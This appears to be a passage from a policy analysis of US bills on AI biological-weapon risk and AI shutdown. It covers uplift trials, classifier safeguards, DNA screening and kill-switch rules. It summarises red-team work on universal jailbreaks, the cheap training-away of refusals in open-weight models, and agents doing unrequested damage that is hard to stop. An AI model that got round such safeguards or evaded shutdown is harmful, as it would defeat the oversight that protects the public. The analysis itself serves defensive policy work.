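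The bill does not define "substantially similar form", and both obvious readings create problems. Suppose a model's answer draws 40 facts from 40 papers, which the user would have had to find among thousands of others, some of them wrong. If a court compares the answer with the papers fact by fact, the model has added nothing, and almost no help will count. If it compares the answer as a whole, almost any tailored reply counts, including a clear explanation of a textbook chapter. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, argues in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that receiving the pieces already assembled is starkly different from searching for them and probably failing.

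The exclusion rightly does not cover information available only from other AI models, but the phrase about assistance has no such limit. A developer could argue that its model's help is "publicly available" because a rival's chatbot, or a model anyone can download, already gives the same help. If a court agreed, once one company had released a dangerous capability, every other company could release it too. Congress could fix this by adding the exclusion's words "from a source other than a foundation model" to the assistance provision.

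The exclusion also covers only information a model "outputs", but AI agents can do work as well as describe it. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that agents can increasingly do some biological design work on their own, whereas earlier models could only give instructions for using the software. The government would have a good argument that running a design program for someone is assistance and falls outside the exclusion.

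A better definition would use uplift, the difference between what people can do with the model and what they can do without it, instead of comparing texts. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Public facts then count toward the baseline only to the extent that people can use them without the model. Applying this definition requires someone to measure the uplift.

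### Knowledge and troubleshooting tests

The cheapest measurement is a written exam. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has roughly 300 questions about laboratory methods and failed experiments, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. A typical question lists four to ten statements, and the person or model must pick all the true ones. With ten statements, a random guess would be right about once in a thousand tries.

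About three dozen leading virologists averaged 22% on the test, although they could use any resource except AI and colleagues, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of experts on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. By spring 2026, the latest models scored 55% to 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.4%, according to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of that model's test results.

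A regulator would have to specify which version of the test to use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, covers only the 107 questions that need no images and warns against reading the result as a score on the full test. The experts averaged 21.1% on those questions.

These tests used to be more useful than they are now. A low score was decent evidence of safety, because a model that cannot answer a virologist's questions probably can't coach a beginner through virology. But a high score is much weaker evidence of danger, since the exam doesn't test whether a beginner could use the model's help in a laboratory. METR observes that companies could rely on the tests only while models did worse than experts. Now that frontier models pass, a law triggered by VCT scores would cover nearly all of them without singling out the worrying ones.

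### Experts and planning exercises

In expert red-teaming, specialists spend hours or days trying to get dangerous help from a model and then judge how good the help was. Anthropic uses such exercises for its higher biological threshold, CB-2, which concerns new weapons. The test is whether a model could replace or greatly speed up expert researchers. The lower threshold, CB-1, concerns known weapons and people with basic training.

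Anthropic gave teams 16 hours to work on stand-in problems with Mythos 5.2, released in November. One problem involved viruses that infect bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the virus exercise thought it impossible to finish in time without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

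No team did the same exercise without the model, so the estimate that two days of work replaced 15 is an opinion. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of CB-2, but complains that the company hasn't explained what higher number would have changed its mind. Anthropic was similarly vague about the previous generation. It judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2, called this "a much less clear judgment" than before, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A company may reasonably make a judgment like that, but an agency would have trouble defending it in court.

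Planning trials compare participants who plan a hypothetical attack with a model against participants who have only the internet. Experts grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. RAND, a research organization, ran an early trial with 15 teams and models from summer 2023, and found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. This result, which people cited for years as reassurance, is now of historical interest. The models were far weaker than today's, and a trial with 15 teams could have detected only a very large effect.

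Gupta and colleagues, mostly at Amazon, ran a much bigger version on a pre-release model, with usable data from 527 participants across the four kinds of weapon. For biology, they recruited people who had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree. Forty-five wrote plans without the model and then revised them with it, 45 never had it, and 49 had it from the start. This let them measure separately how much the model helped people write a plan and how much it helped them improve one.

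Before looking at the results, the researchers defined "material" uplift as a difference that was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons and equal to at least 10% of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. The biological exercises did not meet this standard. Only the radiological ones did, and the company then added safeguards and retested. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of the biological cases, but this evidently did not make the plans much better.

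Setting the threshold in advance is the best feature of this study, and regulators should do the same. The threshold itself is debatable because it requires an effect on both new and revised plans. This protects developers from false alarms, but a model that helped a great deal with only one kind of plan would pass. No one carried out the plans, so the grades are predictions.

Newer models appear to help more. In Anthropic's virology planning trial for Mythos Preview, *Section 2* gives an average score of 0.27 for participants without a model and 0.68 for those using Mythos Preview as an agent. People using it made an average of 4.3 critical errors, against 6.6 with the earlier Opus 4.6. The tasks differ from Amazon's, so the two trials don't measure the same thing, but a null result for one model doesn't show that the next model won't help.

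### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether beginners could solve biology problems at a computer. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between having access to mid-2025 models and having only the internet. Another 47 with technical backgrounds did longer programming and design tasks, each under one of the two conditions, with up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks.

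| Test (percent correct) | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1 | 27.7 | 22.2 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4 | 41.3 | 31.0 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3 | 32.5 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2 | 53.4 | – |

Overall, access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues report the improvement as an odds ratio of 4.16, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The effect is large by either measure and very unlikely to be due to chance.

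The exception in the last row matters for the wording of the FRONTIER Act. On that task, the organizers gave all participants the key scientific paper, and those with a model no longer had an advantage. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because participants had to read the paper but no longer had to search for it. If so, much of a model's help comes from finding the right public document, which the bill's exclusion might not count as help at all. The result is only suggestive, because the organizers also left out part of the instructions by mistake and some models refused to answer.

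The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, nearly double the novices' score with models. The novices were overruling good answers or failing to ask for them. Uplift can therefore grow without any change in the model, as users learn to trust it more or let it do the whole task.

The study is limited because ten people produced all the written answers, participants knew which condition they were in, and some found a few of the questions online. It also did not test laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes from this study and the laboratory trial below that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

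### Novices in a laboratory

The most realistic published test is a randomized trial that Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. Without instruction, they attempted five tasks that used benign materials to model the skills involved in producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them had the internet, and half also had the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the companies' filters for dangerous requests switched off. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

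The main measure, chosen in advance, was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting a beginner's chance of success by about three quarters or making success more than two and a half times as likely.

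The group with models did better on less demanding measures. In growing cells, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the interval of 0.74 to 2.62 includes the possibility of no effect.

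Most experts had expected the models to help more. Before the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including biosecurity specialists, virologists and forecasters with strong records, for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. On average, they predicted that 12% of participants would succeed without models and 27% with them. So few participants actually succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

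These numbers come from mid-2025 models, used by people with four hours of training in how to use them. Forty percent of the group with models never uploaded an image, although the models could examine photographs of an experiment. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it split the work into separate tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate, and models have improved a lot since.

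### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a new trial has 75 people in each group. Four succeed with the internet alone and eight succeed with the model, so the model appears to double their chances. Statisticians estimate how much of this could be luck using the logarithm of the ratio. Its standard error is the square root of 1/4 − 1/75 + 1/8 − 1/75, or about 0.59. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. Converted back from logarithms, it runs from about 0.6 to 6.4, so the model could have lowered people's chances or made them six times as likely to succeed.

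A bigger trial narrows the range, but slowly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, researchers need about 430 people per group:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The first term reflects how sure the researchers want to be, the second measures how much results vary by chance, and the divisor is the square of the difference they hope to detect. Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many people. With 75 people per group, researchers can reliably detect a rise from 5% to about 20%, but they would usually miss a doubling to 10%.

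Time is a bigger obstacle to such trials than money. In an essay published by METR, one of the Active Site trial's organizers puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. But the trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Companies usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The essay proposes large trials about twice a year, each covering several models, to check whether the quick tests that companies run before each release still predict anything.

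Researchers could also get more information from each participant by measuring progress through intermediate steps, which far more people complete. A statute would then have to specify how much partial progress matters, since someone who reaches the fourth of six steps has not made a weapon but may be worryingly close to making one.

### Whether skill is the bottleneck

Sceptics think that most of these measurements focus on the wrong obstacle, because a chatbot that explains virology well doesn't remove the main barriers to making a weapon. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, points out that instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades. Beginners lack the practical skill, which biologists learn from a mentor and through many failures. A student can need 50 attempts just to move small amounts of liquid accurately. The biologist Michael Imperiale makes a similar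 point in the Hindustan Times about getting from a molecule to a working virus. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and a place to work, and few people who want to commit mass murder have any of these.

The Active Site trial is good evidence for this. Its participants had a stocked laboratory, eight weeks and the best models of the day, and about one in twenty completed the core tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, as one would expect if the hard part was learning the manual techniques.

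The details of the trial are less comforting. More than half the people without models taught themselves to grow cells, which the organizers had expected to be hard to learn without a mentor. SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found frequent wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Better models would change little if poor manual skill had been the only problem, but they do fix bad advice.

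Complete beginners may also be the wrong people to study. Someone with a biology degree already has some of the tacit skill and can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites CRISPR-GPT, an AI system for gene editing that junior researchers used to carry out successful experiments. Trials with trained people would be more informative about serious attackers, but METR expects them to be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success on new research is hard to define.

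Automation could eventually reduce the need for manual laboratory skill. In an experiment by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 helped design more than 36,000 protein-making reactions, which a robotic laboratory carried out. The experiment cut the cost of the protein by 40%. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that people still chose the goal, set the limits and improved the materials partway through. A lone attacker has no such laboratory, and a laboratory that rents out its robots can check what its customers order.

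The sceptics are probably right about beginners using 2025 models. Their case is much weaker for trained people using current models, whom a legal definition that mentioned only beginners would miss. The law should name the kinds of user its definition covers, since the same model may help a beginner only a little and a graduate student a lot.

### Who bears the burden when a trial is inconclusive

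Most trials of a practical size will be inconclusive, so the outcome will often depend on who has to prove what. Suppose the law treats a doubling of a novice's chances as meaningful uplift. With the Active Site result, a regulator who had to prove that the models gave any help at all would lose, because the interval extends well below 1. A developer who had to prove that the models did not double those chances would also lose, because the interval extends above 2.

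The FRONTIER Act's definitions don't settle whether a risk must be demonstrated before it counts. They cover a "foreseeable and material risk", and a developer could argue that a risk nobody has demonstrated is not material. The government could answer that mitigation must be "adequate to ensure" that benefits outweigh risks, and that a trial too small to find anything cannot ensure this. Congress should decide the question, because otherwise a court will decide it after a dispute over a particular model.

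If the regulator bears the burden of proof, developers have little reason to run good trials, because a trial with too few participants can easily find "no significant difference" even when the model helps. If developers bear the burden, they have a reason to pay for large trials, but they may be unable to meet the standard. Even for a model that gave no help, a developer would need about 600 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling from 5% to 10%. The law would then, in practice, presume that every capable model is dangerous.

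The leading companies already apply that presumption, so it is less extreme than it may sound. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). OpenAI and Google also increased their precautions that year, when they could no longer rule out such help. A statute that made the government prove uplift before requiring safeguards would demand less than these companies did voluntarily.

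The consequences of the presumption matter as much as who bears it. A ban after an inconclusive trial would harm medicine far too much to be justified by such weak evidence. If the developer must instead have working safeguards, a mistaken presumption means that some biologists get refusals or have to apply for access. METR recommends building the safeguards before any trial shows a need for them, because they take months to develop and they improve with use.

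A workable rule could therefore have two stages. If a model scored high on an up-to-date troubleshooting test, its developer would have to put safeguards in place. The developer could then be exempted by showing in a trial that the model's help to specified kinds of user stays below a stated limit. The regulator would have to approve the trial's size and threshold in advance. Few developers would manage this soon, but the rule would give them a reason to gather good evidence.

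The rule should be stricter for releases that can't be undone. METR's proposal to run trials every six months depends on a company being able to tighten its safeguards if a trial goes badly, which makes a few months of uncertainty tolerable. A company can't do that once other people have downloaded the model's weights, so developers who release weights should have to produce the evidence first.

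## Judging safeguards against biological misuse, including for open-weight models

A developer can meet a requirement about biological weapons by showing either that its model lacks the dangerous capability or that its safeguards keep people from using that capability. Lack of capability is harder for frontier developers to show now that their models outscore virologists on written tests, so most disputes will be about safeguards.

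### What each safeguard stops

| Safeguard | What it stops | Main cost | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | The model learning selected material | Some loss of legitimate biology; errors are hard to correct | Mostly survives |
| Refusal training | Plain requests for dangerous help | Some harmless questions refused | Cheap to remove |
| Classifiers | Dangerous requests and answers that get past refusal training | Extra computing; blocked research | Users can leave them out |
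| Verified access | Strangers using the strongest biology features | Paperwork and delay; some real scientists shut out | Gone |
| Monitoring and bans | Repeated attempts and suspicious patterns over time | Privacy; investigators' time | Gone |

Before training, the developer filters out documents on topics such as making pathogens spread more easily. If it removes too much or too little, it has to redo at least some of the training.

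Classifiers are separate AI models that read each request and response, and stop the exchange if it looks dangerous. Someone who talks the main model into helping still has to get past the classifiers. But they can block a lot of legitimate science, as biologists found with Anthropic's Fable models. The usual remedy is verified access, in which the company checks who a customer is and where they work, and relaxes the classifiers for them. A large university can manage the paperwork more easily than a small start-up. Someone could also steal a verified account, or its owner could misuse it.

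Monitoring can catch a harmful project even when each request looks innocent, but only if the company keeps records of conversations. Some business customers choose services that keep none.

The layers also support one another. If one attempt in 100 gets past the classifiers, a person who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If the company closes the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 10%. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the person can't open another account, which is often untrue.

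### How an assessor measures robustness

Assessors have experts attack the safeguards and record how long they take to find a *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets a model to answer almost any forbidden question. They focus on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon involves many steps, so a single answer is of little use.

The UK AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. The second model's safeguards took about 40 times as long to break, but the institute had found such a jailbreak in every system it tested.

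The number of hours spent testing a safeguard means little unless the regulator knows who did the testing. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a contest in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. A regulator can't compare that with the institute's seven hours, because the contestants were a mixed group and the institute used specialists. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be usable. OpenAI now offers up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of ChatGPT's biological safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). If nobody claims the prize, that is weak evidence that the safeguards work unless the company also reports how many capable people tried.

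In automated tests, a more practical version of Anthropic's classifiers cut the share of dangerous requests that got a useful answer from 86% to 4.4%. Such figures depend heavily on the questions asked. Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) tested the biological safeguards of 14 leading open and closed models. Ten failed every time on one set of questions, and three failed every time on another. A company that could choose its own test questions could therefore largely determine its result.

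False positives, the harmless requests that a safeguard blocks, need just as much care. Anthropic's practical version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and a version from January 2026 refused only 0.05% of traffic. Most traffic has nothing to do with biology, so the rate for biologists could be much higher. If biology made up 1% of requests and all the wrong refusals fell there, the first version would wrongly block 38% of biology requests. A regulator should ask for the rate among working biologists.

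False alarms also use up investigators' time. If a service got a million biology requests a day, 20 of them dangerous, a classifier that caught 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would raise 19 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

Because experts keep finding jailbreaks, the time a company takes to notice and fix one matters as much as the time experts need to find one. Ideally, assessors would measure the company's response from the date the jailbreak first worked, but usually nobody knows that date. With the company's agreement, an assessor could keep using a new jailbreak for a week without reporting it, to see whether the monitoring team notices.

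The assessor should also test the product as customers use it, including any connected software tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an industry brief, warns that general AI systems and specialized biology tools may together have capabilities that evaluators would miss by testing each alone.

### Five researchers who used Claude

Evidence from real users is scarcer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of working scientists using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish such evidence. The company withholds the names of countries and institutions and does not assert that anyone meant harm.

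The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was to carry out the research, which aimed to alter how chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spreads and evades the immune system. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. They banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform later began using other companies' more permissive models for prompts that Claude would refuse.

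In the second case, a researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages on plans to study how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models limited this work to two of its weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mainly clerical help.

The classifiers blocked less in the remaining cases. A customer of another reseller used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The last two researchers were working on venoms and toxins, largely for stated medical purposes. The classifiers, which Anthropic had designed to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, let most of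 this work through. One of these researchers told Claude to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports for a national program.

Monitoring had mixed results in these cases. The classifiers worked well in the narrow area they cover, and investigators found projects the classifiers had missed. But the bird flu work had gone on for weeks, and the bans in the first case didn't last. Anthropic banned the accounts in the toxin cases for breaking its rules on which regions it serves, so a researcher doing the same work in the United States might well have kept the account.

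Nobody can calculate a detection rate from five cases that Anthropic chose. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts, mostly ordinary civilian science, but the search doesn't show how many it missed. A regulator could measure the detection rate by planting test accounts that imitate such projects and counting how many the company notices.

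Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer frontier biology capabilities is through programs for trusted users. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, also wants to limit access to trusted researchers, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026). They are probably right, but an identity check would have confirmed that the people in these cases were scientists. Excluding them requires a judgment about their country or employer. The government already makes such judgments for export controls, and it should not leave this one entirely to companies.

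### After the weights are public

Common federal standards would leave users with fewer permissive American services to try after one refuses a prompt. The standards would do much less about open-weight models, because users can run them without the classifiers and train away the refusals. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of removing the safeguards from a recent model by the Chinese company Zhipu at a few thousand dollars of computing. The committee was discussing hacking, but refusals about biology come from the same kind of training and are probably no harder to remove.

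Filtering the training data is more promising because it leaves less dangerous knowledge in the model to unlock. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats, and saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material for up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text). That was more than ten times better than earlier methods, which developers apply after the main training.

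The filtered models could still use dangerous information they were given, for instance through a search tool. They were also small, at 6.9 billion parameters. A far more capable model might infer some of the missing information from the rest of biology, and a developer can't filter out scientific reasoning and still have a useful product.

Distillation is another way around filtering. Anthropic found that a model distilled from a frontier model can gain dangerous biological abilities even if the copied exchanges contain little biology, and that the original's safeguards don't carry over. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, whose Qwen models are mostly open-weight. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a congressional commission on China, reports that developers had already published over 100,000 derivatives of Qwen by March.

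A developer that wants to publish weights should therefore have to test the model as an attacker might alter it. It would train away the refusals, train the model further on biological data, connect a search tool and then measure uplift. OpenAI did much of this before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and the altered version still fell short of o3, which OpenAI already offered as a hosted service. This is the right kind of test, but its result can go out of date as training methods and data improve.

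### The case for openness

A rule that made open release impossible would sacrifice substantial benefits. Two Republican chairmen who worry about Chinese models acknowledged in a July letter to DoorDash, released by the House Homeland Security Committee, that open-weight models can be cheaper, easier to customize and a way to avoid depending on a few suppliers. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to an outside company. A biologist can use one for legitimate work that a hosted model refuses to do. Safety researchers benefit too, because experiments like *Deep Ignorance* require control of a model's training and weights.

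Most open-weight models are also much less capable than frontier models. If an equally capable model is already public, releasing another adds little danger and may still bring these benefits. This argument doesn't apply to the first public model at a given level of capability.

### What a US rule can reach

The two chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, published their report on 20 November 2026 after a seven-month investigation of DoorDash, Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They found Chinese open-weight models in wide use across the American economy, mainly because of cost, customization and near-frontier performance. Much of this use is hard to track because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, from the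 Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

The chairmen want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. These measures may help against spying and dependence on China, but they would do almost nothing about biological weapons, because a person planning an attack could still use the models elsewhere.

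Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks a wider ban could conflict with the First Amendment because the models are freely available online, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. Such a ban would also be very hard to enforce against someone who already has a copy.

Congress has more power over American companies that host foreign models. Outlook India reports that Airbnb uses Chinese models only through approved US-based providers. The largest open-weight models also need hardware that few individuals own. A law could require hosts to run classifiers and monitor accounts for any model above a set capability level. This would stop casual misuse, but a well-funded group could buy its own machines or rent them abroad.

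It is less clear how the FRONTIER Act would treat an American company that modifies a Chinese model. The July text counts fine-tuning toward the compute threshold, so a company that fine-tuned a foreign model already above the threshold might become a frontier developer, if fine-tuning alone counts as having "trained" the model. Congress should say whether it does, because the Act could then cover ordinary software companies that can't explain how the original model was built.

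The chairmen also propose a national initiative to build American open-weight models, with public computing power, shared evaluation facilities and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. This would give companies an alternative to Chinese models. It would also amount to authorized distillation of frontier models into weights that anyone could download. If Congress funds the initiative, the shared evaluation facilities should include the altered-model test, and a model should have to pass it before its weights are released.

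### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Another approach, *synthesis screening*, works whichever model an attacker uses. Many routes to a biological weapon require custom genetic material, which laboratories usually order from specialist companies. A company that screens orders compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks the customer, and then fills, delays or rejects the order. Screening doesn't stop someone who obtains a pathogen from nature or steals one from a laboratory.

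Federal screening rules cover only part of the synthetic DNA market. The White House issued a framework in April 2024, and ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records that an executive order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace it. The replacement came on 5 November 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, everyone who receives federal life-sciences funding must now buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers that verify both customers and sequences. These duties apply to suppliers and their customers, but generally not to AI developers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls the system workable but notes that Congress would have to extend it to the rest of the market.

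The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), which Senator Tom Cotton (R-Ark.) introduced in January, would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Senator Amy Klobuchar (D-Minn.) also backs the bill, and two House members have proposed a narrower version. Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a June letter calling for it, as did leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

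AI makes the technical side of DNA screening harder. Older screening looks for sequences that resemble known threats, but an AI tool might design a dangerous sequence that doesn't resemble any of them. A federal standard was due to change on 13 October from judging resemblance to judging function. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that less than two weeks before the change, the government still hadn't issued the guidance it had promised suppliers. The November policy requires the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write the standards and tests.

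Even good screening would leave gaps. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. If the 90% applies to the suppliers that screen, just over 72% of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order. They therefore also want to keep it uncertain which suppliers might let an order through.

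Many of the suppliers are abroad. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which argues for putting screening on the agenda of US-China talks. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that many foreign suppliers might adopt screening without a treaty if Washington made it a condition of selling to American customers.

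### Controlling biological data

In September 2026, OpenAI endorsed three bills that it believes would help keep AI from accelerating biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats*. Based on their sponsors' summaries, none of the bills would require AI developers to have safeguards or DNA suppliers to screen orders.

The Web of Biological Data Act would have an Energy Department laboratory build a single secure entry point to biological datasets for US researchers. The laboratory would have a year to start a pilot and five years to finish, according to *Congress Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource* (2026) from NSCEB, the congressional commission on biotechnology that recommended the idea. The AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act would have NIST set standards for making biological data usable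 in AI models, and would set minimum requirements for some federally funded research, according to NSCEB's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act* (2026). The SCALE Biology Act would create a measurement-science program at NIST to make biological data more reliable and support the "safe, secure, and responsible" development of biotechnology, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 8981, Standards and Calibration for American Leadership in Engineering Biology Act* (2026).

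These bills mainly aim to make biological data better and easier to use. They may well speed up medicine, but their link to preventing weapons is indirect, and they would require very little of OpenAI. The Web of Biological Data Act could do the most for security because a single entry point makes it possible to check who is requesting data. Most datasets pose little danger and should stay easy to get. A few, such as results linking particular mutations to how well a virus spreads, could be available only to vetted researchers. Developers would then have fewer dangerous datasets to filter out, and an open-weight model with a search tool could find fewer of them.

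Two more bills, introduced in September, concern the security of the data. One would have the government's cybersecurity agency protect systems holding genetic data as critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* (2026). That would make new results harder to steal but wouldn't restrict access to results already published in journals.

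## Requiring that a model can be stopped

Biological safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing a model. But AI agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools, can also do damage that nobody asked for, so lawmakers want developers to be able to stop them. As a legal duty, controllability requires a developer to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down a model, recognize when to use them, and report what happened.

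Even a developer that runs a model on its own computers may find it hard to stop every copy. A popular model runs as thousands of copies at once, some of them in the data centers of cloud companies that resell it. Closing the app and the programming interface blocks new requests but may not stop agents that are already working. The developer's staff may also use copies that don't go through either one.

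### The AI Kill Switch Act step by step

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) covers only very expensive systems with large sales. Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, must issue rules requiring covered companies to be able to stop a system from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down completely. Companies would have no obligation until the department issued these rules. The department's voluntary standards on how to shut a system down aren't due until day 180, so companies could spend three months under a binding rule with no official guidance.

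The department must also consider requiring a graduated response. A company might slow a system, disable one of its capabilities or move customers to an earlier version before shutting everything down. The department could decide against this requirement, but it shouldn't, because a company whose only option is a complete shutdown will hesitate to use it.

A company must report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. If the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, determines that such an incident "has occurred", the Secretary may order the company to act in proportion to the incident. The company must then preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm its compliance, which the department must verify. The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours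 but must obey in the meantime, and it can be fined daily for defying the order.

Under the Kill Switch Act, the department could order a shutdown only after an incident had occurred, not when one merely seemed likely. The SAFE AI Act, by contrast, would give the government emergency authority over models that "pose a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders also depend on a present or impending risk. Most of the Kill Switch Act's triggers don't require any harm, however, which makes this difference smaller.

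A bigger weakness is that the Kill Switch Act doesn't require companies to monitor their systems. The 15-day reporting period starts when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that kept poor records would have less to report. The FRONTIER Act is somewhat better, because a large developer's published framework must explain how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. But the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists no duty to keep a shutdown capability, so the government could order a developer to suspend a model without having required it to maintain the ability to do so.

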